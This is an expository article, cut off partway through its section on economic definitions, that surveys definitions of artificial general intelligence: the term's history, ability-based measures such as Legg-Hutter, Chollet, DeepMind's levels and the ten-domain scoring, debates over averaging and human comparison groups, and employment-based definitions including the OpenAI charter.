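# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the removal of people from AI development

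## Where the term artificial general intelligence came from, and how AI systems are developed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. Researchers disagree about what "broad" and "human-level" mean, and therefore about which systems would qualify. Some definitions are based on a system's abilities. Others are based on how much human work it can take over, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Still others are based on whether a system can develop its own successor without people. The choice of definition now matters a good deal because several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and since September 2026 some people have held that the AGI era has already begun.

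### The origin of the term

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month study at Dartmouth College for the following summer, and in their proposal they gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and "improve themselves". They listed self-improvement as one of the proposal's seven topics and remarked that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it. They thought that ten people might make a significant advance on one or more of these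 problems in a summer. The phrase "artificial intelligence" seems to have caught on quickly without a formal definition, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out.

The optimism lasted until at least 1970, when Marvin Minsky, one of the four, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and "play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. The actual programs did much less. One early system, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. It could solve logic puzzles, but it learned nothing from them. Another project, Cyc, began in the mid-1980s and aimed to write all of human common sense into logical formulas by hand, which turned out to be an enormous job. During the 1970s and 1980s, most of the field moved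 to programs for particular problems, partly because the original goal had proved so hard. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online history that the computer scientist Pei Wang still updates, describes the outcome as a set of loosely related subfields with no common foundation.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote for a November 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared an arms race in which weapons factories could copy themselves, or run under AI control without workers, so each rival would feel pressure to build up its arms before the other did.

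Gubrud's definition requires systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", to be able to acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They need not resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace human brains in a job, and his examples range from running a mine or a factory to flying an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He thought real systems would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would bypass human equivalence by some unexpected route.

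Gubrud was interested in the replacement of people because he thought they had held arms races back. During the Cold War, he argued, people got tired and went home, made mistakes, and resisted being sent into senseless wars. With computers in their place, a country would have a military machine that it could order into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud also thought that human-level AI systems would probably work as engineers on their own improvement, and do it better than people. He treated this as a consequence of AGI rather than part of its definition, though a system usable in any phase of industry could presumably work in the AI industry too.

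The people who made the phrase common had not read Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities and needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title was "Real AI", which he judged too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed wrong for the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new phrase had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that many psychologists infer because people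 who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Goertzel was told about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The book came out in 2006 and contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", a term Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up from Kurzweil. Narrow AI means programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, described AGI as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains, and that controls itself autonomously with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings" and predispositions. Gubrud had explicitly said that consciousness did not matter, so the term had two quite different meanings before many people used it.

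A small research community formed around the term. About 40 people attended a workshop in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. Wang writes that for many members, AGI was simply the original AI, renamed to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the old label. They did not agree on what AGI was, and they acknowledged this. Wang and Goertzel wrote in the introduction to a later book that the precise definition of AGI is part of what the field studies.

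Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany who worked in AI in those years, told Scientific American that the new name was "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily separated researchers trying to build a machine that could do everything a person can, whose work was treated as meaningful, from everyone else, whose aims now looked frivolous. She adds that many of the supposedly narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a kinder account, in which researchers frustrated by the focus on single tasks wanted to return to the original goal.

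The opening chapter of the 2006 book supports both of them. Pennachin and Goertzel did present AGI as the field's first aim. They also argued that the best way to build one piece of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole, so narrow work contributes less than its practitioners suppose. They called AGI "properly the primary focus" of AI research, so Bryson was right that they ranked it above narrow work. Later events also mostly support her. Wang notes that the systems large companies have presented as steps towards AGI either extend deep learning (the training of large, many-layered networks of simple computing units) or combine existing techniques. These systems came from mainstream research rather than the projects described in the book. To their credit, Pennachin and Goertzel had acknowledged that AGI might arrive "by methods totally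 unrelated to those described here".

### From an embarrassing word to a company goal

For some years, researchers needed a little nerve to use the term in public. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that other researchers treated AGI as if it were a perpetual motion machine. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, began a conference talk by saying he would discuss different approaches to building AGI, but he hesitated before saying "AGI", according to a profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers.

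The embarrassment did not last. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the American company xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that have said they intend to build AGI. Meanwhile, the usual meaning of AGI had narrowed and no longer included Gubrud's mine and factory. Robots still struggled to handle ordinary objects, and Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

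The companies did not settle on one meaning either. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who doubts that general intelligence exists in people or machines, calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the more useful complaint that the term has become so familiar that people assume they share a goal when they do not, which it calls the "illusion of consensus". The paper accepts disagreement about AGI, which it says often reflects a real conflict over what AI research is for, but argues that a shared word makes that conflict harder to see.

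### How a company develops a model

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often many billions. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. A training run sets them, as computers process huge amounts of text or practice tasks, often for weeks, and keep adjusting the numbers to improve the model's outputs. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and tests software.

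A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams. A good score on either does not guarantee good work in practice. Benchmarks are more dependable for comparing models.

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of creating and improving AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into four activities: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (in which they include writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Someone then has to decide how to use the findings. The example below follows these stages through a single project. The project and its numbers are invented.

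Suppose a company's model makes too many mistakes in mathematics. A researcher suspects this is because nearly all the worked solutions in its training text are clean, with few examples of someone making an error, noticing it and correcting it. She wonders whether adding such examples would help. Her team has a dozen other ideas and enough spare computing power to test three. Choosing which to test takes research judgment, the skill of telling which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Before coding agents were widely used, senior researchers made most of these judgments and argued about them in meetings.

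Next, the researcher designs the experiment. She plans to train small models, which cost less, in pairs. The two models in each pair will be the same except that, in the training data for one of them, solutions with corrected errors will replace a twentieth of the mathematical text. She replaces text rather than adding it because any improvement might otherwise come from the extra text. She plans three pairs, each from a different random starting point, because two runs of the same recipe never give exactly the same results. She will test the models on a benchmark of 1,000 problems that are not supposed to be in the training data. A research scientist would typically have done this part, perhaps with a colleague checking the plan for flaws.

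Then someone had to write a program to collect the new solutions and throw out bad ones, change the training software, and write a script to mark the answers. Research engineers did much of this work, though many researchers wrote their own code. The coding could easily take longer than the thinking behind it, and much of that time went on finding bugs.

Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program. For large experiments, Chan and colleagues explain, researchers must spread the work efficiently across many machines and watch for signs of failure, often relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. In the invented project, one machine fails overnight, and an engineer restarts the run from a saved copy in the morning.

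On average, the models trained on the ordinary text solve 610 of the 1,000 problems, and those trained on the new text solve 660. The researcher reads through the answers and finds that 40 of the benchmark's problems also appear, almost word for word, in the new training text. The models trained on that text get all 40 right, while the others average 24. Without those problems, the scores are 586 and 620 out of 960, or about 61% and 64.6%, so the lead shrinks from five percentage points to about three and a half. The idea may still be a good one, but the evidence for it is weaker than the overall scores suggested, and she could only discover this by reading the raw answers. Researchers did this analysis themselves, using ordinary software for the charts and statistics, and usually returned to the first stage with a new question based on what they found.

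In the last stage, research managers decide whether to use the new text in the company's next large training run, since they control the computing budget. That run costs many times more than the experiment, and gains in small models sometimes disappear in large ones. Months later, staff test the finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and senior executives decide whether to release it to the public.

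People used to do every stage of AI development. AI companies now aim to automate this work with AI. Chan and colleagues use "automation" for anything from using AI to suggest hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers that carry out every part of the process.

What would make a system AGI is a separate question from what would let a company develop AI systems without people. A system might carry out the mathematics project from the first hunch to the final analysis but be unable to run Gubrud's mine. An executive might still have to approve the successor to a system that could run the mine, the factory and the battle.

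## Definitions based on cognitive ability

Researchers who define AGI by cognitive ability have to decide which abilities count and how to judge a system that is better at some than others. The four definitions below differ widely on both questions. The first two define intelligence itself and treat it as a matter of degree. The other two set criteria for AGI that rely on a comparison with people.

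### Success in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, defines intelligence in a way meant to apply to any machine and not be based on humans. Legg had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier. The paper condenses ten definitions from psychologists into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

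An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The environment is whatever the agent deals with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. A more intelligent agent would keep track of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

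The formal definition adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon).
- μ is one environment. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
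- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine". A reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10 (real ones would take many more). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so a perfect result in the simpler one adds 128 times as much to the score as a perfect result in the other.

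Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. The weights give higher scores to agents that guess the simpler pattern.

The formula gives sensible results for simple cases. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue would get almost no reward in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded would score higher. AIXI would get the highest possible score. It is an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the greatest expected reward, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did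 not know where people would score. They wondered whether the human brain, much of which is specialised for processing human senses, might do no better than some learning algorithms. The scale therefore has no point that corresponds to human-level intelligence or AGI.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter did not see this as a serious problem, because they thought a definition should capture the concept as cleanly as possible and that tests could then approximate it.

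The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because program length depends on the machine's programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program describing chess could be only a few bits long. Chess would then carry a large share of the total weight, and Deep Blue would count as highly intelligent. When researchers use Kolmogorov complexity to measure a long string of data, the choice of language hardly matters, since translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. In the intelligence formula, however, program length is in the exponent, so a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

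Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that scores on the intelligence measure Hutter had co-invented can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. This machine puts most of the weight on an environment that gives normal rewards while the agent sticks to the policy and no rewards once the agent departs from it. Other machines push the score of AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure was "entirely subjective".

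Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, but they had no principled way to exclude them. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine would make the result depend on the choice of standard. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines. They may well be right in practice, but a measure that depends on the choice of machine is not the objective one they wanted.

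The weights have also been criticised for favouring simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Without it, somebody has to choose the weights on other grounds, and human interests are the obvious choice.

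### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then at Google, accepted that consequence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalization difficulty. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

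On this view, high skill alone does not show intelligence, though in people it is good evidence of it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using an ability to learn that would have worked on many other things. A chess program may instead be strong because its developers wrote knowledge of the game into it or trained it on practically unlimited data. Chollet says developers can "buy" as much skill as they like this way. The program's skill then mainly reflects the developers' intelligence.

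Chollet also answers an old complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something, and then declare that it was never really thinking. He thinks the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. Researchers used intelligence to write a chess program, but it does not follow that the program has any.

To make the idea precise, Chollet separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" that it produces for a particular task. A method for training game-playing networks is an intelligent system in this sense, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Generalization difficulty is then a ratio:

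generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and T is the shortest program that does perfectly in training. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, the same quantity as Legg and Hutter's K. H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given T as input. The ratio lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a system practises on mazes whose exit is always reached by turning right. The shortest program that solves them all just turns right. If the test mazes work the same way, that program needs no changes and the difficulty is close to 0. If the exits can be anywhere, a program that solves the test mazes can reuse almost none of it, and the difficulty is close to 1. A system that does well on the second test has shown more intelligence than one that does equally well on the first.

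Under this definition, two systems with the same abilities can differ in intelligence because they have different training histories. Someone who wants a contract translated has no reason to care whether the translator learned from a thousand documents or a trillion. The history matters when the job changes, since a system that needed a trillion documents to learn one job may need another trillion for the next. Chollet likewise considers it entirely appropriate to measure skill if the specified task is all that anyone wants from the system.

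Chollet also denies that any intelligence is general in an absolute sense. He compares it to physical fitness: a very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but could not survive on Venus or in most of the universe. Human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. Chollet therefore describes general intelligence as "a spectrum" tied to some range of tasks, and considers the value of one range over another subjective. He holds that a human frame of reference is legitimate, and also necessary because researchers can currently assess only human-relevant tasks. His own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of grid puzzles that assume only knowledge that infants seem to have, such as that objects persist and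 that small numbers can be added.

This definition is harder to game than a plain test of skill, but it shares some of the problems of Legg and Hutter's. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the machine chosen to interpret the programs. Bennett considers it pointless to assess software by itself, because the hardware and the surroundings also determine whether it succeeds. He prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Bennett calls human-level definitions "anthropocentric and hard to quantify", but his own threshold is also based on human ability.

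*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems about right. A system that learned quickly but knew almost nothing would be promising, but few people would call it AGI until it had learned more.

### Performance and generality against skilled adults

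Sixteen years after *Universal Intelligence*, Legg helped to write *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that defines AGI using a grid called Levels of AGI. One dimension is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example at the time |
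|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
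| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system has to reach the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is judged against that of fluent, literate people. In September 2023 chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding, but they remained at level 1 because most of their other abilities had not reached that standard.

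Morris and colleagues designed the grid to judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, which rules out consciousness as a requirement and sets their approach somewhat apart from Chollet's. They count what a system could do in a demonstration, even if nobody has deployed it. They also wanted tasks that people value in real life over tasks that are easy to score. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, because a capable system need not work unsupervised.

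The grid helps explain why people who agree about the facts disagree about AGI. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues place that view at level 1 and the economic definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. They think most older definitions fit level 2.

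However, they did not say which tasks belong in the generality column or whether any are compulsory. They also did not set a pass mark, saying only that it would be a very high percentage and probably less than 100%. They envisaged a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. A critic can show that a system falls short by finding things that people can typically do and it cannot. Once new failures become rare and peculiar enough, people can ignore them for practical purposes.

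The label "Competent AGI" (level 2) can describe systems with very different abilities, depending on which tasks are chosen. If the list includes drafting contracts, reading X-rays and translating from Finnish, a system has to match the median skilled person at nearly all of them. No human could do this, since nobody has trained for so many occupations. If the list is limited to things that almost everyone learns, an ordinary adult would pass.

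### The ten domains of a well-educated adult

More than thirty researchers tried to supply the missing list in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The standard is one adult rather than the combined expertise of all educated adults, so a system would not need to know every profession. The definition excludes physical skills, and the researchers do not claim to measure economic value.

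The definition's list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The theory is a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition starts from 16 broad abilities listed earlier by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of its co-authors, leaves out six physical or sensory ones, and derives ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

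Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
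| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from earlier experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
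| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are no guide to the systems of late 2026, and the project's website, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives no scores for other models. They still show that GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, none of them from long-term memory or speed. The memory tests used tasks that most people find easy, such as recalling what the user had said the day before about the ending of a novel, or formatting a balance sheet according to a rule agreed earlier in the week. The group called such an uneven profile "jagged".

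Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests designed for people might not be valid for machines. Human intelligence tests work partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who solves difficult number puzzles can almost certainly also remember a conversation from the day before, but a tester could not assume this of GPT-5. The ten-domain list addresses this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, and recommend rewording questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. A machine might still do well on all the listed tasks and fail at a similar task that anyone would find easy.

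*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for naming its comparison group precisely. It adds that the underlying theory is independent of AI, but the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the pass mark are not, and that researchers should disclose those choices. For example, McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, while the ten-domain definition counts them separately, which gives them a fifth of the total weight. If they were combined into one of nine equal domains, GPT-5 would score about 61% instead of 57%.

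### Whether an average can measure generality

A larger question is whether to average the domain scores at all. A system that scores 100% in nine domains but has no long-term memory storage, and so scores 0% in the tenth, averages 90%. If the overall score is instead that of the weakest domain, the same system gets 0%. A system that scores 90% in every domain gets 90% under either rule.

The choice makes no difference to the official threshold, because an average of 100% requires 100% in every domain. It matters to anyone who uses the score to measure how close AGI is, or who would accept a lower threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a very similar case. They say that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its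 power, which fits poorly with adding up points.

The weakest-domain rule fits the word "general" better, because calling a system general implies that it has no crippling gaps, and an average can hide such gaps. In the invented mathematics project described earlier, the system with 90% might design and analyse the experiment brilliantly in an afternoon, but the next morning it would remember nothing about the result. Its perfect scores in mathematics and reading would not help unless someone had kept a record and gave it to the system to read. Developers use workarounds of this kind, such as feeding a model huge amounts of earlier text at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions", and argue that they use a lot of computing power and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

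Taken literally, though, the weakest-domain rule gives absurd results. A blind professor would score zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A system that scores zero in one domain also gets the same overall score as a system that can do nothing, and improvements outside the weakest domain do not change the score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise in a family of averages that mathematicians call generalized means. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is

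M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. At p = 0 the result is the geometric mean (multiply the n scores and take the nth root), at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati computes the result for all values of p from −1 to 1 and averages them. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

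These lower figures are a useful warning about the original totals, but their exact values deserve little weight. Any zero score makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the size of that number affects the result. For the imaginary system with nine perfect scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 25%, while replacing it with a hundredth gives 63%. Fourati also observes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's benchmark, where two versions of the model scored roughly 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be similar.

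A simpler rule would be to set a minimum standard in each domain that the others depend on, and to use the average only to track progress above it. Long-term memory would be one of these domains, because a system that cannot retain anything new cannot build up a new skill over days or weeks. Both Chollet and Morris et al. treat learning new skills as essential to generality. The case for including vision is weaker, as the example of the blind professor shows. The choice of essential domains would have to be defended, but debating it would be more useful than debating small differences in average scores.

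### What "human-level" refers to

Suppose a company wants to know whether its system translates contracts from Portuguese into English at a human level. Most adults cannot do this at all, so even a very poor translation would beat theirs. Under Morris and colleagues' rule, the company would compare the system with people who have the skill. But a professional legal translator is much better than a fluent amateur, and does better with a reference library, or with a week instead of an hour. The system, too, might produce one draft for a few cents, or pick the best of a hundred drafts for a few hundred dollars. Depending on these choices, the same system is far above human level or well below it.

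Whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools is an especially awkward question, which Morris and colleagues leave open. They suggest that the answer depends on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, one should probably compare it with a person whose car has modern driver-assistance features. If people could use AI in every comparison, the standard would rise with every improvement in AI. A new model would have to outperform a professional using last year's model, or perhaps the new model itself.

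In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that the phrase "human-level intelligence" names no definite property and calls it "a sociological comparison". People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed limit on time or other resources. Majumdar also argues that matching a representative human would not establish generality, because human competence is adapted to a narrow range of circumstances and people fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

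Majumdar instead treats AGI as a relation. A claim that a system is AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget that covers computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. Without these, he says, the claim is undefined rather than false. He also argues that a small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as AGI, if the change brings in more of the tasks at which the system fails badly.

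Human ability varies, but one could argue that measurement needs only an agreed comparison group. Horses also vary in strength, yet a horsepower is a fixed quantity because engineers agreed on a number. Researchers can likewise agree to compare a system with the median professional translator, working for one day with a dictionary and no AI, and then test which does better. Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar by having 100% on their scale represent a person who has mastered all ten domains, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Chollet's formal definition also allows for stipulation, through a function that assigns a value to each task.

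The reply succeeds, and Majumdar's account allows for it, because a claim that specifies its tasks and budget is well defined. But people often use the phrase "human-level AI" without specifying either, and the reply does not make that use well defined. It also does not justify conclusions about tasks outside the test. A system that beats the median translator on commercial leases may do badly on marriage contracts. Performance on one kind of document probably predicts performance on the other better for people than for machines.

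Stipulating a definition of AGI cannot settle which human comparison the term should use. If one laboratory chose the median adult and another chose the best specialist in each field, they could both measure the same system correctly and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Further testing would not resolve the disagreement, because they would have to argue about the purpose of the comparison. An employer, for instance, wants to know how the system compares with the person who would otherwise do the job, at that person's wage, rather than with a well-educated adult in general.

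## Definitions based on economic work

Several definitions of AGI are based on how much of the work in the economy AI could take over from people. These definitions don't require a list of mental abilities, because the labour market already provides a list of things people will pay for. However, they are difficult to apply without deciding what counts as taking over work and how to add up different kinds of work.

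### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. The test counts jobs that machines can do, even if employers still give them to people. An employer may keep people on because of a union contract, or because customers like them.

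Thousands of separate programs, one for each job, could in principle pass this test. Nilsson argued against that approach and wanted researchers to build a single system with fairly modest built-in abilities that could learn any of those jobs through teaching and practice, much as a new employee does.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is something like a partial employment test. It collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI performed on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

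Success here means "minimally sufficient quality", which is close to what Nilsson meant by acceptable and well short of doing better than a person. The sample also includes only tasks that a language model could attempt, so it cannot show what share of all work AI can do. And a job is a good deal more than one task. If a job consists of 20 tasks and a system succeeds at each 97% of the time, it gets through all 20 without a failure only 54% of the time. At 88% per task, the figure drops to 8%. (This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody catches them, which is too pessimistic for most offices.)

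### The OpenAI charter, clause by clause

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known economic definition, but nearly every word in it can be interpreted in more than one way.

A system would fail the charter's "highly autonomous" condition if it did excellent work but needed a person to break every job into steps and approve each one. The charter does not give a measure of autonomy, and human employees are not fully autonomous either. A junior lawyer still counts as doing the work when a partner reviews the drafts. A sensible reading might be that the system should need no more supervision than a skilled employee in the same post. Morris and colleagues place the charter definition at level 4 of their grid but rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a system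 could have all the ability required for level 4 and still not satisfy the charter.

The plural "systems" seems to allow Nilsson's thousands of separate programs, even though no single program would be general in any ordinary sense.

The charter's phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans, and it leaves out cost. A system that translates better than any professional but costs $10,000 a page outperforms humans in quality, yet almost nobody would use it. Another system might translate slightly worse than a professional for almost nothing, and take over much of the translation work without outperforming anyone. Either AGI as the charter defines it or mass automation could therefore arrive without the other.

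Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes physical work, so the system or systems would probably have to do a good deal of cooking, building and nursing. Many people read the phrase more narrowly. Fortune (2025), for example, described OpenAI's public definition as covering "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks", performed as well as a human or better. That version drops manual work and also lets a system qualify by matching human performance. A further problem is that a nanny is paid for the same care that a parent gives a child unpaid.

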